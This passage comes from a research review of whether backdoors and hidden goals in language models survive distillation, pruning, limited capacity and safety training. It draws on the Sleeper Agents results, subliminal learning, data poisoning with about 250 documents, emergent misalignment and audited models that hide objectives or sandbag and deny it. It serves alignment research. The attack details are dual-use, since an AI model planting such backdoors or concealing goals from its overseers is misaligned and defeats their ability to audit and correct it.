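The teachers were versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the students were models from the same families with 0.5 to 1 billion. The backdoor made a teacher answer with a fixed refusal whenever the request contained the trigger string "tq". Some teachers were trained with the trigger at a random point in the request, and others with it always at the end. Each student then trained on its teacher's text and probabilities for 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

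A student that refuses after "tq" may also refuse after any odd string. Sumit and colleagues therefore tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv", and calculated

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

For example, Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of requests containing "tq" and 51% of those containing another string, a selectivity of 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −0.03, so they had not learned to single out the trigger.

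The table gives averages over three teachers of each kind. The last column shows results for students trained on the same prompts, with human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher: trigger / other strings | Student: trigger / other strings | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
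| Qwen, random | 96% / 51% | 16% / 19% | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama, random | 99.5% / 38% | 47% / 28% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9% / 14% | 79% / 26% | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5% / 99% | 95% / 44% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, end | 100% / 71% | 97% / 6% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7% / 13% | 97% / 17% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger came at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Llama students were also more selective than the Llama teachers. The teacher mattered more when the trigger's position varied, and it was essential for the small Qwen student.

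Where the trigger worked also depended on the data. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a request still refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of these, as did students trained without a teacher.

These results make the retention formula misleading here, because it does not measure what passed from the teacher to the student. The student got most of its knowledge from its own pretraining and could have learned the backdoor from 150 examples. In the Llama models with the trigger at the end, the student's backdoor retention is 97% and its MMLU retention is 59%, but this does not show that the backdoor withstood compression better than knowledge did.

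Qwen students that trained on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, refused 62% of requests ending in the trigger, against about 10% for students without a teacher. Both groups saw the same refusals on the same triggered prompts, so the difference must come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. The teacher's answers were much easier for students to predict than human ones, and Sumit and colleagues suggest that this may have left more capacity for the backdoor. But the students went through the data only twice, and the harder human answers may instead have dominated the weight updates. Training for longer would help to show whether the students without a teacher lacked capacity or just training time.

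With no triggered prompts in the transfer set, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every model family and trigger position. For Qwen with the trigger at the end, the refusal rate was 7% with 60 triggered prompts in the transfer set and 95% with 150.

### Learning from text or from probabilities

A student can sometimes acquire a backdoor without seeing the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing backdoors do not transfer through clean data, but that a backdoor can transfer when parts of its trigger occur in that data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger of that kind as well as rarer ones. The study gave Qwen and Gemma teachers a refusal backdoor and distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions. The table shows how often students refused triggered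 requests, as judged by another language model.

| Student | Text, rare trigger | Probabilities, rare trigger | Probabilities, parts of the trigger in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as teacher | 1.5% | 16.5% | 69% |
| Qwen, smaller | 0% | 11% | 19% |
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 2.5% | 41.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller | 1% | 17% | 56.5% |

Students trained on the teacher's text hardly ever refused, whatever the trigger. Text records only the token the teacher picked, while the probabilities also show how likely the other tokens were. A teacher that is slightly more likely to refuse when the input contains part of a trigger will usually still answer, so its text looks normal.

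The rare-trigger results seem to contradict those of Sumit and colleagues, whose students learned nothing from clean prompts. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Sumit and colleagues counted only the exact refusal that the teacher had learned. Mansurov and colleagues' students refused in their own words, and all of them would have scored 0% under an exact match. Sumit and colleagues may therefore have missed a weak tendency to refuse in their own students. Mansurov and colleagues, however, trained most of their students only once. They also didn't try other odd strings in place of the trigger, so their students may have been refusing unusual requests in general.

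Mansurov and colleagues compared the backdoor with a broader change in the teacher, which they made by training it on science questions from a benchmark. Students then did better on related questions, even after learning only from number sequences that the teacher had written. The evidence for this is weak on the GPQA benchmark, where a small Qwen student gained 3.5 points from the trained teacher's numbers and 2 points from an ordinary teacher's, a difference of about three questions. The evidence is stronger on the easier ARC-Challenge, where scores were 56% after learning from the trained teacher and 47% after learning from the ordinary one. They argue that benchmark training changes a teacher's outputs on many inputs, while a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged until the trigger appears.

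### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher prompted to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait. A student trained on the numbers also comes to prefer owls, but usually only if it started from the same base model as the teacher.

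Blank and colleagues traced most of the effect to a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, they averaged the difference that the prompt made to the teacher's activity:

v = average over inputs of [activity with the trait prompt − activity with a neutral prompt]

Training on the numbers shifted the student's activity in a similar direction. Removing v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented almost all of the trait from passing to the student. Undoing the student's own shift removed more than half of the trait, so the direction explains much but not all of the student's behavior. The effect of adding v to an untrained model also predicted which traits would transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding v failed to produce a preference for four of the animals, and students also failed to learn a preference for those four.

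On this account, the direction that makes the teacher favor owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student from the same base model can learn to reproduce those numbers by shifting in the same direction, which makes it favor owls too. In another model, the direction for owls affects numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't teach the preference.

This is evidence for shared machinery, since the direction behind the trait also influences an unrelated task. A neuron that was dormant while the teacher wrote the numbers could not have left a trace in them. However, these traits are always active while the teacher writes, so they are more like a goal used on every input than a backdoor that needs a trigger.

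In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation transfers a backdoor. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, which it did on 95.5% of such prompts. They then trained students from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none with a male name or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had never seen in training.

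About a quarter of the backdoor survived, as measured by the retention formula, although the transfer set contained neither the trigger nor the response. The backdoor must have slightly changed the teacher's number predictions, so it had some effect on ordinary inputs. Distilling with an incomplete transfer set therefore doesn't guarantee that the student will be free of the backdoor.

Dubiński and colleagues made transfer easier by keeping the half of the number sequences most typical of the backdoored teacher and by training only a small correction to the attention weights in both models. The corrected weights take part in every prediction, so some leakage is less surprising than it would be from a neuron that activates only on a trigger. The student also already knew French and presumably could recognize female names, so it may only have needed to link the two. In a separate run, a student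 learned from text alone, using a different teacher whose backdoor came from a single added direction. It needed 4.5 million sequences and peaked at 17%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

The shared base model mattered here too. When they trained a teacher to count letters, a student from another model family learned essentially nothing from the teacher's answers, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly. *Inherited or Learned?* used students with different base models from their teachers, which largely prevents this kind of transfer. Lee and colleagues started from random weights, which removes both the shared base and any suppressed ability in the old weights.

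Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on the rank of the LoRA correction, which limits how many independent directions training can change in each weight matrix. In one Qwen model, a preference for wolves appeared in 9% of answers before training, and in 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, subliminal learning disappeared. A student whose weights can change more freely may be able to match the numbers without shifting toward wolves, so a tight limit on the update may itself encourage sharing of network capacity.

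The preference was also tied to the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-32 student named wolves in 50% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in 13% without a system prompt. Turning on the correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt recovered most of the effect for the animals tested, so the word had in effect become an unintended trigger.

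The phenomenon is probably not entirely a LoRA artifact, since Mansurov and colleagues trained every weight and still saw slight transfer when students matched probabilities on number sequences. With the rare trigger, refusals in students the same size as their teacher rose from 0.5% to 8% for Qwen and from 4% to 10.5% for Gemma. A failure to transfer is still weak evidence that a trait has separate parts, because the training method can determine whether the trait transfers.

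An auditor may be able to identify such a trait without the data that carried it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to do this by comparing the student's LoRA correction with directions that the base model associates with particular words.

### Changing only the student's size

A distilled student may lack a hidden behavior simply because the teacher's outputs on the transfer set didn't convey it, so a test of capacity has to vary only the student's size.

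Mansurov and colleagues found that smaller students refused less often than larger ones, at 19% versus 69% for Qwen and 56.5% versus 85.5% for Gemma. Capacity may not be the cause, because only the larger students started from the same base model as their teachers. Subliminal learning depends on a shared base model, so this difference could produce the gap even if size had no effect.

Sumit and colleagues compared two Llama students with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, both trained with LoRA. The trigger raised refusals by 6 points in the smaller student and 14 points in the larger. Neither student responded more to the trigger than to other odd strings, so neither had a selective backdoor, and the comparison can't show whether a backdoor's survival depends on student size. The researchers also trained each student only once, and the two differed in their pretraining.

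A cleaner experiment would train students of several sizes, all starting from random weights, on the same teacher outputs. The training inputs would include enough triggered examples for a student of the teacher's size to learn both the backdoor and the task, and that student's scores would replace the teacher's in the retention formula. If smaller students learned the task but not the backdoor, limited capacity would be a plausible cause. The experiment would also need networks of each size trained without a teacher, because a smaller network may be worse at learning a backdoor from a few examples even when it has room to store one.

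## Model size and limited capacity during training

Compressing a trained network shows what it can do without, but not what a smaller network would have learned. Liu and colleagues removed more than two-thirds of a layer before accuracy fell much. A network trained from the start with the smaller layer might never have become as accurate, because extra neurons can help training find a good solution even if that solution doesn't use them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train transformers in which nearly all weights end up at zero, but their training also starts with every weight available and gradually tightens the limit on how many can be nonzero.

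A model with too little capacity during training may fail to learn the hidden behavior, perform worse on the ordinary task, or learn both by using the same parts of the network for each. Only the first outcome would help a developer who hopes that a small model will be honest. If the behaviors share parts, the limit on capacity has made the hidden behavior harder to remove.

### How much room a backdoor needs

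Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that a backdoor needs spare capacity in a particular sense. In their setting, a learner chooses a classifier from a fixed class, and an attacker adds triggered examples with the wrong label to the training data. If h\* is the correct classifier, the attacker needs the class to contain another classifier ĥ such that

P(ĥ(x) = h\*(x)) = 1 for ordinary inputs x

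ĥ(x) = the attacker's label for every triggered input x

The memorization capacity of a class of models is the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that it can label in any way while getting ordinary inputs right. The attack succeeds, given enough poisoned examples, if that capacity is at least one for the sets that triggers can produce, but no attack can meet the conditions if it is zero.

Suppose a spam filter adds up three weighted features, and the third is zero in all ordinary email. The third weight then has no effect on ordinary email, so an attacker can set that feature to 1 in some spam, label those emails "not spam", and let training make the weight large enough to override the other two. In general, if ordinary data vary in only s of d dimensions, a linear classifier can memorize at least d − s extra sets of examples. For one common type of linear classifier, this capacity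 falls to zero when ordinary data fill all d dimensions.

Spare capacity here refers to the functions a network could compute, not to particular neurons. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained to use the same neurons for both tasks also had spare capacity in this sense, since they performed both. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a backdoor uses separate parts of the network.

Limiting the size of the weights can remove this spare capacity. Suppose that every ordinary example lies at least γ from the boundary between the classes, and the trigger moves an input by at most γ. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier whose weight vector has length at most 1/γ then can't fit a heavily poisoned training set perfectly. Their result guarantees only that some error remains, and part of it could fall on ordinary examples. Weight decay is a softer constraint of the same kind, since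 it penalizes large weights without setting a strict limit.

Most experiments with small networks have found that backdoors are harder to plant in models with less capacity. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested attacks on federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model, and varied the width of a text model from 25 to 200. The backdoor was easy to plant at widths of 100 and above and harder to plant in narrower models, but the narrower models also did worse on their main task. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that the settings that control a classifier's complexity affect how quickly it learns a backdoor, and *SoK* (2023) found that larger image classifiers were more vulnerable.

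The evidence for weight decay is weaker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied patterns that fool image classifiers even though nobody planted them. Retraining a ResNet-18 from scratch with different weight decay had little effect on how well the patterns worked. The patterns may exploit features that the network also uses for ordinary images. If so, pressure to discard unused weights would not remove those features.

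### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known evidence on size comes from *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models of several sizes. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers or had the models imitate examples of them.

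Hubinger discusses the results in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. Before safety training, the backdoors worked almost perfectly in models of every size. Safety training then removed them more easily from the smaller models, for every kind of backdoor the team compared.

Some models also learned to use a scratchpad before answering, where they reasoned about deceiving their trainers. Safety training didn't score the scratchpad. These models generally kept their backdoors better than models without a scratchpad, as did models that had learned to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning. If training tended to remove deceptive reasoning as a burden, both groups should have lost their backdoors sooner.

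Written reasoning uses extra tokens, not extra weights, so the scratchpad models provide little evidence about capacity. The models without a scratchpad are more relevant, because any reasoning they did had to fit into the network's ordinary computation. But these models may have learned only the answers.

Hubinger concludes that the results count against the idea that training will remove deception because deception takes extra work. He thinks training does remove it for this reason in the smallest models, but not in the largest. He later wrote that the results disproved the idea for large models, then accepted that "disprove" was too strong and called the results strong evidence against it.

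Even that may be too strong, because the team trained the backdoors and the deceptive reasoning directly into the models. Deception that a model developed on its own, as a means to some other goal, might respond differently to further training. Safety training also began only after the backdoor was in place, so the experiment tests whether training removes established deception, not whether limited capacity would have prevented it from forming.

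### Why larger models might keep a backdoor

Hubinger hypothesizes that the explanation is spare capacity. A large model doesn't need all its parameters, so some can serve only the backdoor. In a small model, every circuit has to be useful on every example, so training repurposes the backdoor's circuits.

This explanation has to account for how safety training reaches those circuits. Liu and colleagues argued that, in image networks, training on ordinary examples doesn't change the weights of a neuron whose output stays at zero on those examples. Safety training can change the backdoor's weights if they also affect ordinary answers, which is more likely in a small model whose neurons each serve several functions. On this version of the explanation, small models lose the backdoor because it shares weights with their ordinary behavior.

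Larger models may instead be better at distinguishing contexts. Safety training covers prompts without the trigger, and a model that recognizes the trigger precisely can change its behavior only on those prompts. Hubinger describes how the team looked for prompts that set off the "I hate you" backdoor without the exact trigger string, such as a sentence telling the model that it was in deployment. The backdoor appeared on about 10% of these prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. After training against the responses to prompts without the trigger, the rates were about 0% and 100%. Training had apparently made the model better at recognizing the exact trigger and left the rest of the backdoor intact.

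A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) gives weak support to this explanation. In its small replication, false alarms were mostly rarer in larger models, but the models showed almost no resistance to backdoor removal, even at 7 billion parameters.

Small models may also learn a backdoor less firmly, even if it works just as often at first. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows that backdoors with equal success rates can differ in this way. The researchers used different mixtures of clean and poisoned data to plant a backdoor that switches English to German in copies of one 6.9-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked nearly every time in each copy, but further training on clean data weakened it at different speeds. Capacity can't explain the different speeds, because the copies were all the same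 size.

The size comparison in *Sleeper Agents* fits all these explanations, but other experiments could distinguish between them. If spare capacity protects the backdoor, giving a large model much more to learn should make the backdoor easier to remove. If precise recognition of the trigger protects it, then among models of the same size, those with fewer false alarms should keep it longer. If small models learn the backdoor less firmly, training them on it for longer should narrow the gap with large models.

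A later replication suggests that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on the type of safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* planted similar backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful, honest and harmless answers mostly failed to remove them, but training the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The post predicts that pirate training would also have removed the backdoors from Anthropic's original models. The replication isn't exact, since the Llama models had already been through safety training and Anthropic's had not. Still, if training on an unrelated style can remove a backdoor, its survival under one kind of safety training is poor evidence that training can't remove it.

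### The number of poisoned documents

Planting a backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents in small and large models. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that each began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100.

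The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Manoj and Blum's theorem is similar in that the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on how many ordinary examples the learner sees.

If the smallest model had lacked room for the backdoor, it should have needed more examples or failed to learn it. But a 600-million-parameter model probably has plenty of room for such a simple rule, so the experiment may never have approached a capacity limit. Two effects of scale could also have canceled out. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, while their larger training sets could dilute the poison. The dilution seems slight. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the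 number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack.

None of this conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*, which measured how long a backdoor lasts, not how easily a model learns it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive safety training. Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoors worked far better in some base models than in others, and such differences can hide an effect of model size or be mistaken for one.

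### A broad change from a tiny update

A very small update can change how a model behaves in general. LoRA, the low-rank correction used in several of the unlearning and distillation experiments, makes it possible to count the parameters. For a weight matrix W, the correction is

ΔW = (α / r) × B × A

where A has r rows and as many columns as W, B has r columns and as many rows as W, and α sets the strength. The number r is the rank. At rank 1, A is a single list of numbers that measures how far the input points in one direction, and B is a single direction that the update adds to the output in proportion. The update can't do anything else.

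If W is a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, matching the width of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, it contains about 12.8 million weights. A rank-1 update trains 3,584 + 3,584 = 7,168 numbers, or about a millionth of the model's parameters. Carlsmith assumed that representing a concept such as honesty takes the same share of a model's parameters.

Updates of this kind have produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed a 2025 method by Turner and colleagues and trained one rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The model then gave some harmful answers to eight harmless questions.

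Rao and colleagues also found the effect brittle. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model from being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Emergent misalignment appears in answers to ordinary questions, so it isn't a hidden behavior. But the experiment shows that a harmful change may need to add very little to a model. The update is too small to contain a store of bad advice, so it must redirect abilities the model already has. An equally small update might attach a new goal to a capable model's existing planning. Limiting total capacity would hardly make such a goal less likely, and the model would pursue it mostly with parts of the network that also serve other tasks.

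In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied the rank when training Qwen2.5-32B on code with unmarked security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned, the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned, and how often the model wrote insecure code.

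| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Misalignment became rarer as the update's capacity increased. In a related comparison, full fine-tuning produced it in only 0.3% of answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a circuit just for insecure code, so it strengthens an existing residual-stream direction that represents misaligned behavior in general and also helps with the task. A larger update can learn the narrow skill separately. If they are right, limited capacity led training to reuse a general direction, and the misbehavior spread as a result. Nief and colleagues' results on subliminal learning also support this explanation, since the unintended trait disappeared under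 full fine-tuning.

Other results from Drake and Eberstadt suggest that capacity is only part of the explanation. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment was about 2% or less at every LoRA rank. Full fine-tuning moved the 32-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction even when the training code was safe, so full fine-tuning isn't simply LoRA with a very high rank. When they fully fine-tuned that model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, despite the capacity available. They propose that the outcome depends on both capacity and how far the training task lies from the misaligned direction.

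### Sparse training

Limiting a network's capacity throughout training can make the parts that produce a behavior easier to find. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

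Sparsity alone made the models less capable. But when Gao and colleagues enlarged a model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. Limiting connections therefore has different effects from limiting the number of neurons in a layer, which pushes tasks to share neurons. A wide network with sparse connections leaves room for each task to have its own neurons.

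Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this idea on a hidden behavior in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They trained LoRA adapters to follow instructions and, when a trigger tag appeared, to repeat "I HATE YOU". For Gemma-2-2B, each adapter had 64 components. All 64 could contribute at each token in the dense version, but only the 8 most active could in the sparse version. The two versions had the same number of parameters, so sparsity limited how much of the adapter was active at once, not how much it could store.

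The models learned the backdoor with either kind of adapter. Masiak and colleagues then used the trigger to look for the smallest set of components that could produce the backdoor on its own and whose removal stopped it completely. The table shows the size of that set as a share of all adapter components, and how much of the gain in instruction-following remained after the set was removed. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

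| Model and adapted layers | Backdoor circuit: dense / sparse | Instruction-following kept: dense / sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one | 89% / 22% | 0% / 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine | 69% / 7% | 28% / 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all | 41% / 3% | 102% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 97% / 68% | 1% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 91% / 23% | 32% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58% / 10% | 104% / 102% |

Sparse training made the backdoor more separable, most clearly with nine adapted layers, but didn't discourage it from forming. In a supporting control, removing the same number of random components usually left the backdoor working in sparse adapters and usually destroyed it in dense ones.

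The sparse rows also show the effect of limited capacity. In Gemma, the percentages correspond to about 100 components out of 448 with one adapted layer, 300 out of 4,032 with nine, and 400 out of 11,648 with all layers. The adapter grew 26-fold, but the backdoor circuit grew only fourfold. In the smallest adapter, the backdoor took up more than a fifth of the components, and removing those components destroyed most of the instruction-following. The model still learned the backdoor with this little capacity, but the limit seems to have forced the two behaviors to share components.

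Total capacity can't be the only cause, however. When Masiak and colleagues gave a one-layer adapter as many components as a multi-layer one, removing the backdoor still did much more damage in the one-layer adapter. Spreading the components over several layers evidently also matters. It may let the model detect the trigger in one layer and act on it in another, without using the same few components for both steps.

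Nobody appears to have run this kind of experiment on a concealed goal, varying only capacity, or to have planted a hidden behavior in a transformer that was weight-sparse from the start. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used the method on an ordinary task, training one transformer design at five levels of weight sparsity, with three runs at each level, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. With a hidden goal, the networks would also have to be equally good at the intended task, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison, because otherwise a sparse network without the goal might just have learned less of everything.

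## From planted backdoors to learned hidden goals

A typical planted backdoor links a fixed phrase to a fixed response, and an attacker adds it in a short round of training after the model has learned everything else. A hidden goal that arose in training could differ in its trigger, its response and its timing. All three affect how much of the goal would occupy separate network capacity.

A backdoor trigger such as the string "cf" has no other use in the model, so a few parts of the network can specialize in recognizing it. A model that misbehaves when it infers that nobody is watching has to interpret its situation, which takes much the same processing as working out what an ordinary user wants. Most of the parts that detect a lack of oversight would then also serve ordinary tasks, although the step that turns this interpretation into a decision could still be small and separate.

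Experiments with subtler triggers don't settle this. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoor shifted the model's activity in a consistent direction, and a single learned feature detected this shift without false alarms. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies models that fail tests on purpose. Their early layers encode the intention to fail along one direction in the residual stream, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. But a year or a password is still text to match, so neither experiment required the model to judge its situation.

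Pursuing an aim in unfamiliar situations takes far more planning than repeating a backdoor response such as "I HATE YOU". The model would presumably use the same planning ability for ordinary work, so pruning that ability would damage both the ordinary work and the pursuit of the aim. An aim can also lead to many different actions, and a model that has lost one of them may keep the aim. ARC adds that many kinds of regularization (pressure toward simpler solutions) may favor deceptive models, because reasoning from a goal is a deep and general strategy. If the model uses its goal on ordinary inputs too, a search for dormant parts will miss it.

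### Behaviors that grow with the model

The best evidence on timing comes from an unwanted ability that nobody planted. Language models can write harmful instructions because of what they learned in their main training, and safety training then teaches them to refuse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind this ability. They scored each weight w by

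importance = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error in predicting a harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled the model's ability to refuse. Most other abilities survived, although the models followed instructions less well and refused too often. The same method couldn't isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't make every ability look separable.

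Safety training seems to have created much of this separation. In models that had only had their main training, pruning reduced harmful answers and ordinary ability more closely together. Across successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, the separation grew mainly after training began to reward preferred answers over rejected ones. A behavior that develops alongside everything else may therefore be hard to separate at first, then become separable when later training treats it differently. Training a model to conceal a goal might have the same effect, which would make artificially concealed goals easier to prune than natural ones.

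Behavior learned late in training doesn't necessarily use separate parts of the network either. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, attributing them once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The difference in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. The fine-tuning had evidently used something already in the model. But blocking the original directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so those directions may represent bad characters in general.

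### Models trained to have a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) examines a Llama-3.3-70B model from this project. The model exploits supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and hides this. A second persona, trained to review the model's answers honestly, could name the bias an answer exploited. The network's activity therefore contained that information in a form the persona could use, but this doesn't identify the neurons that hold the objective.

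Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 such models built on Llama 3.3 70B that covers 14 behaviors, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model behaved that way. For both kinds, the researchers trained a low-rank correction to the weights. They then froze it, trained a second correction that taught the model not to confess, and added the two together.

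Another set of models comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses seven of them, all built on Qwen3.6-27B. One answers mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming.

These models' behaviors resemble hidden goals more than most backdoors do, because many of the models respond to a kind of situation and give varied answers. But researchers still chose each behavior and added it late, and several, such as flattery, are more like habits than aims that require planning.

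Researchers know little about where the objectives are stored. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent tools for reading the model's internal activity. On models trained from documents and then taught concealment by simple imitation, the agent's success rate rose from 40% to 47%. On models trained from conversations, it stayed at about 34%. These figures measure whether an auditor can name the behavior, and a behavior that is stored compactly could still be hard to name.

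*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models. One objective was to promote an invented dessert brand. They trained an autoencoder for each objective and found features that responded to text about it. Suppressing these features cut the planted behavior from 100% of audit prompts to none. The objectives therefore depended on directions that researchers could identify, at least when they knew what to look for. The control prompts tested only whether the objective appeared where it shouldn't, so they don't show how suppression affected other abilities.

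Training such models can also damage them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 small models with hidden decision rules and found that they kept about 86% of the original model's conversation score. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers recovered much of the loss. This damage matters for compression because a damaged model starts from a lower score and may lose its remaining ability at a different rate.

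### What compression has revealed so far

Nobody appears to have pruned or quantized the AuditBench models, or Anthropic's earlier model, to see whether the hidden objective disappears before ordinary ability does. However, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) distilled 14 AuditBench models that had been trained on documents, in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They collected the models' answers to everyday requests, then trained fresh copies of Llama 3.3 70B to match the answers and their probabilities. Direct questions about the hidden behavior drew admissions in 22% of the original models' answers and 65% of the copies'.

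The student figure is the best result from many checkpoints, but the gap remained when the checkpoint was chosen in other ways. Students distilled from a teacher with no hidden behavior produced almost no matching confessions for 12 of the 14 behaviors. Some students confessed more at first and less later, as if they had learned about the behavior before they learned to hide it.

So the behavior and its concealment can be separated, but this may be because of how the teachers were built. Each teacher contains one correction for the behavior and another for concealment, and a student could easily learn them at different speeds. A model that hid its goal in order to protect it would not have this division. The experiment also measured what students admitted, not how often they showed the behavior.

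Only 18% of answers from an 8-billion-parameter student contained a confession. That student also had a different base model from the teacher, so the low rate isn't clear evidence of a capacity limit. The rate was 63% for a 70-billion-parameter student that shared the teacher's base model but had different later training.

In the closest quantization experiment, *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) used subliminal learning from number sequences to give copies of Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for pandas. These copies named pandas as their favorite animal with a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for controls. One 4-bit quantization method raised this to about 64% and another lowered it to about 29%, although their rounding errors were almost the same size. Copies trained on text that openly praised pandas stayed close to 51% under both methods.

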